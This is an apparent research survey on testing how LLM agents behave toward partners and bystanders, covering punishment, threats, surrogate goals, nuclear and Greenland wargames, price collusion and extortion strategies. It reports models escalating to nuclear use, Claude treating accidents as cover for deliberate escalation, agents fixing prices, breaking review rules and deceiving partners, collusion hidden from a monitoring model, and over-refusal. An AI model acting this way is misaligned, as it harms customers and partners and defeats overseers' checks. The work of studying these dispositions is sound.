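In a punishment game from *Persona Vectors in Games*, the evaluated agent and another agent are supposed to share a pool of money equally. Each gets $25, but the other agent takes an extra $15, and the evaluated agent can pay $5 to make it lose $15. If the game ends there, paying cannot deter a later offence, so it indicates punitiveness or a wish for revenge. *Outraged AI* (2025) removes revenge as a motive by making the language model an observer. Over 60 trials, the model watches one player divide money with another and decides whether to punish an unfair split that has cost it nothing. An agent looks vengeful if it pays only when it is the victim, and punitive in general if it also pays on behalf of strangers.

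Rejecting a bad offer may also be ordinary bargaining, as when a buyer walks away to get a lower price. The tester can rule this out by making the offer final and telling the agent that it will never meet this partner again. An insult doesn't change the payoffs, so the tester can make the same final offer with and without an insult and compare how often the agent rejects it.

Agents can punish one another for reasons other than retaliation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) simulated a game in which language models contributed tokens to a common fund and could then pay to punish one another. The punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted how much it dealt out in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and +0.12, which suggests little vengefulness. But agents that contributed more were punished more, and contributions in the last round were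 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower when agents could punish. In the human experiment that the simulations copied, the option to punish raised contributions by about twelve tokens. A test that measured only retaliation would miss that these agents punished without supporting cooperation.

### Threats

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the person an agent represents. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory. The agent must decide whether to give in.

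In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats. This could reflect a firm policy or a failure to consider the harm if the threat were carried out. Other models, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas unless the victim ends an advertising campaign. Such threats are useful controls because an agent that gives in to one has probably not understood why a threat should matter. Oesterheld and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that the models would resist pointless threats and respond less uniformly to real ones. Their main results therefore don't show how the models respond to threats by default.

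Refusing to give in to a threat may lead the threatener to carry it out, but the refusal is not in itself hostile. A counter-threat is better evidence of coerciveness, meaning a tendency to use threats rather than just the ability. The tester should also run the same negotiation with a partner that makes no threats, to see whether the agent makes threats without being provoked.

### Simulated nuclear crises

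Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) reports an experiment that combined threats with ambiguous moves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games over 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself. Every turn, both leaders simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

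The software had a 5% to 15% chance of making a nuclear-level action more severe than the player had chosen. Only that player knew the change was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games. The opponent saw the same move whether it was accidental or deliberate, so it could treat the two differently only if the other player explained and it believed the explanation. It had reason to doubt such explanations, because in several games Claude reasoned that its own accident could serve as cover for deliberate escalation.

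The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threatened strategic strikes in 76%. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest option any model used was returning all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Three games reached strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two an accident turned a less severe choice by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war.

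Much of the escalation was a response to the rules and the scenarios. Territory moved towards whichever side chose the more severe action, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no settlement could improve both sides' scores. Much of the escalation was therefore competition rather than conflict, as conflict is defined here. One scenario included a warning that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and another included a warning that allies would defect if the leader backed down.

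Deadlines also seem to have made GPT-5.2 escalate further. Its median peak, on an escalation scale that ends at 1,000, was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

Outcomes also varied with the partner. In the scenario about allies, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself and never went beyond hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. Against Claude, the same scenario escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base. Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities. These comparisons rest on very few games, as Payne acknowledges. The experiment is good evidence that the models will escalate when escalation wins, but much weaker evidence that a partner can draw them into a conflict they would otherwise avoid.

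In an earlier wargame, a single instruction greatly reduced escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had one small model, Mistral-7B, play all eight countries in a 14-day simulation that began without a crisis. The average escalation score was 6.37. Telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting lowered the score by 57%, to 2.76. Making the model's output less random lowered it by 48%.

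Because the same model played every country, the new instruction changed the evaluated agent and all its partners at once. Each country may have become more restrained, or it may have met less provocation. A tester could find out by changing the instruction for only one of the eight countries.

### The Greenland sovereignty game

In May 2026, Adl and Williams used eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and China's Kimi K2.6, to simulate the Greenland dispute. In each game, six models played the US, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. Four of the eight possible actions counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance.

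Under the ordinary prompt, 10.7% of actions were escalatory. The share rose to 28.6% when the prompt presented American acquisition of Greenland as a real possibility, but was 10.9% when the prompt instead emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. All eight models became more hostile under the acquisition prompt. The increases ranged from 0.015 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.183 for Kimi K2.6, apparently on an index that also counts lies and norm violations.

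The provocation here came from the prompt. All six players received the same scenario, so it could affect both the country that started a dispute and those that responded. The 28.6% combines American coercion with Danish retaliation and doesn't show how much of each occurred. A scripted US that made the same moves under both prompts would isolate the other five players' responses.

One comparison came closer to a change of partner, because Russia's instructions in some games cast it as a spoiler that benefits from division. The escalation rate was 16.1% in those games and 22.2% when Russia had no such role, although the researchers had expected the spoiler to increase escalation. They suggest that an obvious troublemaker may lead the others to show restraint and turn to institutions. A hostile partner therefore doesn't always provoke hostility, at least when the rest of the group can unite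 against it.

The percentages come from the English-language games, but 317 of those 2,572 games appear to be mock runs with no real model. The analysis seems to include them, since its number of actions matches the full set of games. The software also recorded a cooperative offer whenever a call to a model failed, which happened in 9.3% to 14.1% of rounds, depending on the model. These recorded offers probably lowered all the escalation rates. The rise under the coercion prompt is large enough that its direction is likely right, but its exact size is doubtful.

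### Surrogate goals

Some conflicts will occur however well an agent bargains, so another approach is to make them less harmful. Suppose Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless the agent withdraws from a local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers.

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that Bob gives his agent so that threats can target something he doesn't care about. He might tell the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

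Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, because both threats work equally well. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to harmful threats.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models this goal. For each of their 101 scenarios, they wrote a version in which the threatener would burn money instead of harming the victim. The agent should give in to this version exactly as often as it originally gave in to the harmful one. They compared four methods:

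- The simplest was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt and tell the model to adopt one.
- Another was to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further, on examples of the right responses.
- A three-step method had the model check for a surrogate threat, rewrite it as the corresponding harmful threat, and respond to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so that the model deciding how to respond never saw the surrogate threat.
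- The last method was the same, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning reproduced the original responses most closely, with the three-step method just behind. Prompting alone did much worse. But fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour by about 9% in unrelated situations where money might burn, while the three-step method changed it by 1% to 5%, depending on the model, so the researchers preferred the three-step method overall.

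The models were old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and could only give in or refuse. A real agent might instead call the police or run its own advertisements, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be when the threat is to burn money.

A successful surrogate goal would reduce the harm to Bob but not the number of conflicts. The agent would refuse just as often, and Alice would still waste her $100. A tester who only counted executed threats would therefore miss the improvement. Testing an agent with a surrogate goal requires harmful, surrogate and pointless threats, scored by the harm that follows.

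### When retaliation is justified

An agent that never retaliates can't start a feud, but others can coerce it. Suppose Denmark announces its policy in the US–Denmark game and the US then chooses. The table shows the payoffs when the US pursues its own interest and when it applies pressure regardless.

| Denmark's policy | Self-interested US | US that always applies pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
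| Resist only if the US applies pressure | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Denmark always accepts, a self-interested US applies pressure and gets 3. If Denmark will resist pressure, the US does better by offering a partnership, so Denmark's willingness to resist raises its own payoff from 1 to 2 without any conflict. If a tester used only the partner that always applies pressure, submission would look like the better policy, because resisting would lower both Denmark's own payoff and the joint payoff.

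Payne's games suggest that this problem is more than theoretical. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. It lost all four such games against other models, whose leaders escalated because they trusted it not to respond. An agent that always submits also lacks what the Cooperative AI Foundation wants, which is dispositions that lead to mutual benefit even when exploiters are present.

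Deterrence works only if the partner expects retaliation. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose multiple nuclear strikes on the last one. Gemini had expected a conventional attack, so GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons could not have deterred it. Credible resolve was also not enough to keep the peace. Claude was rated highly credible when it played against itself, but that game still reached nuclear use by turn 4.

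A test can allow for justified retaliation by measuring more than whether the agent hit back.

**Proportion** compares the harm the agent does with the harm it suffered. Suppose a partner in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma defects once and then always cooperates. Tit for tat loses 3 points from the defection, and the partner loses 3 from tit for tat's retaliation. Grim trigger also loses 3, but its retaliation makes the partner lose 27.

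**Duration** is the number of hostile moves an agent makes after its partner returns to cooperation. Unlike tit for tat, grim trigger does badly on this measure.

**Willingness to settle** covers feuds in which every response is proportionate, such as the alternating defections between tit for tat and its provoker. The tester can have the partner propose a truce and keep to it. If the agent keeps defecting, it alone is prolonging the feud. The tester should check what the agent does as well as what it says, because Adl and Williams found a game in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing the US, invited dialogue while choosing coercive actions.

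The terms of the settlement matter too. When the US applies pressure, Denmark could end the conflict by accepting a payoff of 1, which would leave both sides better off than deadlock. But a test that penalized Denmark for refusing would again reward submission. The tester must therefore decide which settlements an agent may reasonably refuse, and payoffs alone cannot determine this. A workable rule is to count a refusal against the agent only if the offer restores what both sides had before the first hostile move.

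## Partners that draw the agent into harming bystanders

A settlement that both players welcome can still hurt people who had no part in it. When two sellers end a price war by agreeing to charge more, both earn more, but their customers pay higher prices. Payoff minimisers, welfare minimisers and provoking partners usually leave at least one player worse off, so their effects appear in the players' payoffs. A bystander-harming partner, however, can be polite, reliable and generous to the evaluated agent, and neither player has reason to complain.

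The tester therefore has to record an outcome that the players' payoffs omit, and to separate the partner's share of the harm from the agent's. In the ten-round price game, a partner that always keeps its price high costs the customer 20 even if the agent undercuts it every time, so an agent that joins in adds another 20. With *b*(*a*, *s*) as the bystander's payoff, as before, the harm the agent adds is

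*b*(*a*₀, *s*) − *b*(*a*, *s*),

where *a*₀ is a reference agent whose conduct the tester considers acceptable. The reference can't simply be the agent that is best for bystanders, because customers would do best if the seller gave its goods away.

Bystanders can come to harm by three routes. In *collusion*, the players cooperate, and their gain comes from outsiders' loss. A *neglected side effect* comes from an ordinary deal, as when a retailer's agent and a haulier agree on night deliveries and the lorries keep residents awake. In *recruitment*, the partner wants a particular person or firm harmed and uses the agent to do it, perhaps by asking it to post false reviews of a competitor. A test of one route can miss the others, since an agent that refuses to fix prices may still agree to night deliveries without considering the residents.

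### Competitive and monopoly prices

Most of the evidence concerns pricing, where economics supplies a reference for acceptable conduct. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had language models set prices in a simulated market. Each unit costs the seller $1. If seller *i* charges *pᵢ*, the share of potential buyers who choose it is

*qᵢ* = exp((2 − *pᵢ*)/0.25) / [1 + Σ exp((2 − *pⱼ*)/0.25)],

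where the sum covers all sellers and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives two benchmarks for this market. A seller that raises its price alone loses some customers to its rival and others altogether. When both sellers charge the same price and neither can gain by changing it,

*p* = 1 + 0.25/(1 − *q*),

where *q* is one seller's share. With two sellers *q* is about 0.47, so the *competitive price* is $1.47. Someone who owned both sellers wouldn't mind customers switching between them and would worry only about those who stop buying. The *monopoly price* is therefore

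*p* = 1 + 0.25/(1 − *Q*),

where *Q* is the share of potential buyers who buy from anyone. *Q* is then about 0.73, and the price is $1.92.

Two of Keppo and colleagues' agents, told to value future profit, settled on a price of $1.80. The demand formula implies that, for every 100 potential buyers, the sellers' combined profit rises from $44.6 a round at the competitive price to $65.4 at $1.80. The buyers' surplus, meaning what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, falls from $71.5 to $42.3, so the buyers lose $29.2 while the sellers gain only $20.8. A tester who added up only the sellers' payoffs would record an improvement of almost half.

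### The same agent with different partners

The agents in this experiment could not send each other messages. Each saw up to 100 past rounds and then chose a price. A run ended when all prices stayed within 5% of the lowest for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. The table shows results for a patient agent, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, paired with different partners. Each average covers ten runs.

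| Partner | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | $1.801 | 22% |
| A smaller model (14 billion parameters) | $1.775 | 21% |
| A copy that values only the current round's profit | $1.619 | 10% |
| A copy that cannot see the agent's past prices | $1.576 | 7% |
| A Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.583 | 8% |
| A Q-learning program with fixed behaviour | $1.506 | 2% |

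A Q-learning program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been after each pair of previous prices, and usually picks the price with the best entry. It reacted to the language model's prices but did not help hold them steady. In one run the language model wrote that it was keeping its price at $1.59 to foster cooperation, then dropped to $1.51 when the program kept undercutting it. Customers paid less because of the program, but the language model was still trying to keep prices up.

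Prices never settled in the Q-learning runs, so Keppo and colleagues report the lower of the two final prices for those runs. The average customer may have paid somewhat more than the last two rows show.

Their theoretical model helps explain why patience and information matter. Suppose a seller earns *C* a round while the high price holds, *D* in the round when it undercuts, and *N* once competition returns for good. Its partner notices undercutting with probability ρ. The seller keeps to the high price only if the weight δ that it places on the next round's profit, relative to the current round's, satisfies

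δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / [*D* − *C* + ρ(*C* − *N*)].

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is again 1/2 if the partner notices everything, but it rises to 2/3 if the partner notices half the time. The condition must hold for both sellers, so one impatient seller breaks the arrangement. In this model, the worst partner for customers is patient, watches prices closely and punishes every cut.

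Replacing one copy of the larger model with a smaller model made little difference to the final price, so the gap in ability did not protect customers. The mixed pair took more than twice as long to settle as two copies of the larger model. The larger model held a fairly steady price from early on, and the smaller one gradually followed.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also tested groups of three, four and five patient agents. They compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but competition among more sellers would lower that price. Garra's formulas extend to larger groups and give the benchmarks below.

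| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Above $1.47 | Above the group's competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three agents reached the full monopoly price without exchanging messages. Four took far longer to settle and overcharged by about as much as two did. Five did not settle within 1,000 rounds, but their customers still paid at least 15% more than the competitive price for five sellers, even though Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion fails with that many. The 15% is a minimum because it too is based on the lowest price in the final round.

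A third seller can also lower prices. Garra ran two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents with two prompts from earlier work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. One prompt told the agents not to undermine profitability, and the other reminded them that lower prices sell more. The agents charged $1.73 on average with the first prompt and $1.40 with the second. Garra then added a seller that picked a random price between $1.43 and $1.52 each round. The two agents' averages fell to about $1.33 and $1.29, both below the new competitive price of $1.39.

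Some of the price drop is ordinary competition, since the extra seller lowers the competitive price by 8 cents. That could explain most of the 11-cent fall under the second prompt. Under the first, the price fell by 40 cents, so the random seller probably also disrupted the way the two agents followed each other's prices. With only seven runs per condition, the size of the effect is uncertain. A warning that a regulator was watching lowered the first prompt's average only to $1.58.

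### Telling the agent not to collude

Keppo and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in five runs per condition. Two patient agents settled at a price of $2.31, well above the monopoly price. At that price, the sellers earn about $48 per 100 potential buyers, little more than under competition, while the buyers' surplus falls sharply, to about $11. When instructed to avoid collusion, the same pair charged $1.04, close to cost.

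The instruction worked less well with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, reports that these agents kept prices up even when their prompts told them not to collude. The paper also describes steering the agents towards collusion or competition in ways that another language model could not detect from their written reasoning. A tester should therefore check the prices themselves and not rely on the agents' instructions or explanations.

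### Replacing a colluding partner

If a partner has drawn an agent into collusion, the agent's operator might try replacing the partner. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with three models. Pilots in two simulated markets gave no usable result, because fresh agents had no existing habit of competing. In the main experiment, pairs of agents checked computer code and then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after seeing its partner's complete log. Logs were at least 2,000 characters long and each message could hold only 200, so the rules required both agents to reject. But agents earned points for correctly judging whether their partner's work was right, which usually favoured accepting it.

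Once a pair had twice accepted each other's work, Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh copy that had no memory of the earlier episodes. The results depended on whether the reward continued:

- **Without the reward**, the newcomers never accepted unverified work, so no pair colluded. The remaining agents still accepted it in 56% to 99% of their verdicts, depending on the model.
- **With the reward**, collusion often returned. It re-formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. For Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek's model colluded again in every run either way.

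Collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs even when the newcomer was built on a different model. Once the reward had stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion every time. A test of a fresh copy may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves after weeks with a colluding partner, so testers should also evaluate the agent with its accumulated memory.

The likely victims are the people who rely on the code checks, but the experiment did not measure any loss to them. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted only 2 of 135 faulty items. They had learned to break a rule they could not satisfy, which is less alarming than being willing to approve bad code.

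### Cartels in a vending simulation

Vending-Bench, a simulation from the testing company Andon Labs, has a model run a vending machine business for a year. In its Arena version, several models compete at the same location and can email one another, so they can collude openly. According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" after forming a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

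In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, hesitated more before doing much the same. It considered whether a rival's pricing proposal was collusion that somebody might report, decided that the simulation's rules didn't forbid it, accepted, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened other agents with a price war if they broke the agreement. A test for coerciveness would count those threats against it, even though carrying them out would have helped customers.

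Joining a cartel and starting one are different dispositions. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which explains only part of the difference. To separate the two dispositions, a tester needs one partner that proposes a cartel and another that is willing to join but never raises the subject.

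In July 2026 Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and China's Kimi K3 against one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email under pseudonyms and soon began coordinating prices. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. This deceived its partners but saved its customers a cent a bottle, and customers would have saved more if the other models had responded by cutting their prices. An action that harms an agent's partners can therefore reduce the harm to bystanders.

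The models could also email their simulated management, but according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, every message received the same automated reply and nobody intervened. A test in which management could respond and intervene would show whether an agent reports a partner's proposal. Reporting it is better for customers than quietly declining it while the other sellers go ahead.

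These runs are good evidence that models will fix prices when the rules seem to allow it and profit is the goal, but weaker evidence of how much customers lose. The accounts don't include competitive prices for the drinks, and a 34% rise from a very low price might only bring a drink up to that level.

### Side effects and named victims

Published experiments in which one agent asks another to accept a deal that harms an outsider are hard to find. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests agents that represent one person while talking to another, but nearly all the harm it measures falls on the person represented. For example, an agent selling a used car may reveal the owner's lowest acceptable price. Only one of the paper's six categories concerns other people's secrets, as when an agent names the witnesses to an incident.

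Li and Shi's harm score also counts refusals of the owner's legitimate requests. Three of the 13 models had harm rates above 50%, almost entirely because they refused too much. Such models might do well in a test of bystander harm, since an agent that refuses most requests will also refuse some harmful ones. Li and Shi's results therefore can't replace that test, but the test should include their check for excessive refusal.

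A test for neglected side effects could offer the agent two contracts that differ in cost and in the harm they do. Suppose the night deliveries save the retailer *g* and cost the residents *h*. An agent that gives outsiders' losses a weight *w*, compared with its owner's, will accept only if

*g* > *wh*.

The tester can fix *h* at $100 and vary *g*. An agent that switches to night deliveries only when they save more than $30 has a *w* of about 0.3, while one that switches for any saving has a *w* of zero.

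An agent may have a *w* of zero only because it never noticed the residents. To check, the tester can run the negotiation once with the harm to them stated plainly and once with only a map and a timetable from which the agent could work it out. An agent that protects the residents only when the harm is stated lacks attention or ability, while one that ignores them in both versions has a worrying disposition. The partner might also keep the agent from noticing the harm, for example if a friendly haulier steers the conversation towards cost and away from the route.

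Testing for recruitment requires a different design, because the harm is now the purpose of the request. The tester should give only the evaluated agent access to the review site. Otherwise the partner could post the false reviews itself, and the victim would suffer whatever the agent did. A control in which the partner asks for honest reviews would show whether the agent objects to the harm or just refuses unusual requests. The tester could also have the agent's owner make the harmful request, to see whether the agent protects the victim or just distrusts strangers.

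### Who counts as a bystander

A bystander takes no action in the interaction, but customers in the pricing experiments react a little to price. About 94% of potential buyers buy at $1.47 and 82% at $1.80. They still count as bystanders because a formula decides what they buy, and they can't bargain with the sellers or punish them. If AI shopping agents negotiated for them, customers would become players. The same overcharge would be just as harmful, but it would count as a loss of joint welfare instead of bystander harm.

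Bystanders can also have opposing interests. A competitor outside a cartel benefits when the cartel raises its prices, because some of the cartel's customers switch to it. When an agent cuts its price, customers benefit but that competitor loses sales. If every lost sale counted as harm, ordinary competition would count as harmful and price-fixing as a way to prevent that harm.

The competitive price avoids this problem in pricing, because a rival could not reasonably expect to keep the sales it loses at that price. Other harms have no such standard reference. For the night deliveries, a tester could compare the residents' situation with what it would have been under no contract or under the daytime contract. If shops would stand empty without a contract, the residents might be better off with night deliveries than with no contract, but worse off than with the daytime contract. The daytime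 contract is the fairer reference because both agents could have chosen it.

The law does not settle the matter either, because customers who pay $1.80 lose the same amount whether or not the sellers' collusion is legal. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* explains that the major economies punish explicit price-fixing but largely permit *tacit* collusion, in which firms keep prices up without an agreement. Keppo and colleagues' agents never communicated, so their conduct might well be lawful, while the vending models' emails look much more like an explicit agreement.

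One objection is that a stricter standard for AI would be unfair, because people may lawfully watch a competitor's prices and follow them. The position paper argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain, and that AI agents do not find it hard. This argument is convincing for two sellers, since all ten pairs of patient sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study settled on a high price without exchanging messages, but less so for five sellers, who never reached a stable price. In either case, a tester can report the harm and the legal risk as separate results.

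The tester should judge the total loss to bystanders as well as the loss to each person. A customer who pays $1.80 instead of $1.47 loses only 33 cents and may never notice, but buyers together lose more than the sellers gain.

### Agents that can't coordinate

An agent may avoid harming customers only because it is bad at making money. Keppo and colleagues told two GPT-5-mini agents to maximise their immediate profit, and they charged $1.05, far below the competitive price. At that price they would earn less than $5 per 100 potential buyers, compared with $44.6 at $1.47. Customers benefited greatly from this mistake, but that isn't evidence that the agents cared about them.

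In other cases the agent has the skill but lacks a suitable partner. The language model that tried to hold $1.59 against a Q-learning program would have looked harmless to anyone who saw only the final price. The groups of five were similar, since they wrote at length in their reasoning about the danger of a price war.

A tester can make collusion progressively easier to learn whether an agent is unable to collude or chooses not to. The agent could first play against a copy of itself, then exchange messages with that copy, and finally play with a partner that proposes a specific price and keeps to it. If the agent overcharges as soon as it has a cooperative partner, its earlier low prices reflected a lack of opportunity. If it can explain how a cartel would raise its profit and still declines to join, the tester has much better evidence that it is disposed to protect customers.

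## Why an agent that is hard to exploit can still be unsafe

To measure harm to bystanders, a tester has to decide who they are, what they lose and what they could fairly expect. Exploitability is easier to measure because the players' payoffs are enough. It would be convenient if a good result on exploitability made the other tests unnecessary, and a tempting argument suggests that it does:

1. An agent that is hard to exploit loses little, whoever it meets.
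2. Partners that can't gain from attacking the agent have no motive to attack it.
3. The agent's interactions are therefore safe.

The agent's losses are small only relative to what it could have guaranteed itself. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects has the best possible guarantee, 10 points, but two copies of it playing each other each earn 20 points less than they could have by cooperating. The claim about motives doesn't account for faulty partners, saboteurs and rivals that profit outside the game, any of which might abandon Halpern's bargain.

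Even if both claims were true, the conclusion would not follow, because they concern only what partners do to the agent, and the agent may be the one doing the harm. Depending on the definition, low exploitability either guarantees the agent a minimum payoff *u*(*a*, *s*) or limits how much its partner can gain. Neither guarantees a minimum for the partner's payoff *v*(*a*, *s*) or the bystander's payoff *b*(*a*, *s*). An agent that left every partner with nothing would look very hard to exploit, because no partner could gain anything.

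### Rivals and extortioners

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call an agent's policy a *rival* if its long-run average payoff is at least as high as its partner's, whatever the partner does. Always defect, tit for tat and grim trigger are all rivals. Tit for tat can finish a few points behind, as it does when an exploiter defects in the last round, but this barely changes its average over a long match.

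The guarantee covers only the difference between the two payoffs. It holds if both players average 3 a round, if both average 1, or if the rival averages 5 and its partner 0.

*Extortion* strategies are rivals that take most of the gains from cooperation. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can force the two average payoffs to satisfy a fixed relation, however its partner plays. With the usual payoffs, the relation is

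*u* − 1 = χ(*v* − 1),

where *u* and *v* are the extortioner's and the partner's averages, 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always three times its partner's.

The strategy needs to remember only the previous round. One version with χ = 3 cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
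|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The partner's best reply is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then cooperates in about 7 of every 11 rounds and averages 3.73, while the partner averages 1.91. Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory would not help the partner.

This agent does very well on tests of exploitability. The joint payoff is at least 2 in every round, so the relation keeps both players' averages at 1 or more, and no policy can guarantee itself more than 1. But the extortioner's partner can never average more than 1.91, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation. A tester who looked only at exploitability would approve an agent that takes three-quarters of the available gains from anyone who cooperates with it.

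A partner that understands an extortionate strategy can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both players, in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum. Refusal may work against a player who notices it and can change strategy, but it can't win better terms if the strategy is fixed. An operator who deploys an agent with a fixed extortionate strategy therefore leaves its partners to choose between a poor deal and a pointless conflict.

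Two copies of the agent do even worse against each other, because each one's gain over mutual defection would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) explains that this makes extortion unstable in large populations. A newcomer that gives in to extortioners earns more from them than they earn from one another, so it can spread.

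An extortioner can still harm the people it meets in the meantime. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the match was long enough and people knew they faced a computer, extortion earned the program more than a generous strategy. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff from mutual cooperation.

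### Friendly rivals

An agent can protect itself and still cooperate. Murase and Baek call a policy a *friendly rival* if it is a rival and two copies of it settle into mutual cooperation even when they occasionally make mistakes. Tit for tat and grim trigger would qualify only if mistakes never happened. When they do happen, an agent has to forgive an accidental defection and punish a deliberate one without knowing which it has seen.

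Murase and Baek searched every deterministic policy that uses only the last few rounds. They found no friendly rivals among policies that remember one round and only 8 among the 65,536 that remember two. About 7 trillion policies that remember three rounds are friendly rivals, but that is only about one in 2.6 million.

One of them, CAPRI, follows five rules:

- **Cooperate** while both players are cooperating.
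- **Accept** punishment after defecting by mistake.
- **Punish** a partner that breaks off mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
- **Recover** cooperation if either player cooperates after a spell of mutual defection.
- **In any other case**, defect.

Suppose two CAPRI players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In the next round the other player punishes the defector, which reverses the payoffs, and both then return to cooperation. Each loses 1 point to the accident, whereas two tit-for-tat players would fall into alternating defections. If the partner had defected deliberately and kept defecting, CAPRI would have lost only the first round.

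Nobody gains by exploiting a friendly rival. Suppose a friendly rival averages *y* a round and its partner averages *x*. A rival never averages less than its partner, so *x* ≤ *y*. The joint payoff is at most 6 a round, so *x* + *y* ≤ 6. Therefore *x* ≤ 3, which the partner could have had by cooperating. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) extends the argument to larger groups.

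Yet even a friendly rival can do serious harm. Suppose CAPRI plays an agent that always cooperates, and CAPRI defects once by accident. CAPRI then cooperates for one round, as it would when accepting a punishment, but its partner doesn't punish it. CAPRI's rules don't cover this case, so it defects, and it keeps defecting for as long as its partner cooperates. This reduces the partner's payoff from 3 a round to 0.

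Murase and Baek wanted strategies to take advantage of unconditional cooperators because, if unconditional cooperators did as well as everyone else, their numbers could drift upwards until defectors had plenty of victims. But of the 7 trillion friendly rivals with three rounds of memory, only about 4.3 trillion do this, and the other 2.8 trillion do not. Both groups protect themselves equally well by Murase and Baek's standard, so a test of that protection could not distinguish between them.

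Friendly rivals can also be well suited to a cartel. If cooperating means keeping a price high, two CAPRI sellers will deter deliberate undercutting and quickly raise the price again after an accidental cut. The customer therefore pays the high price in nearly every round.

### What protection can cost

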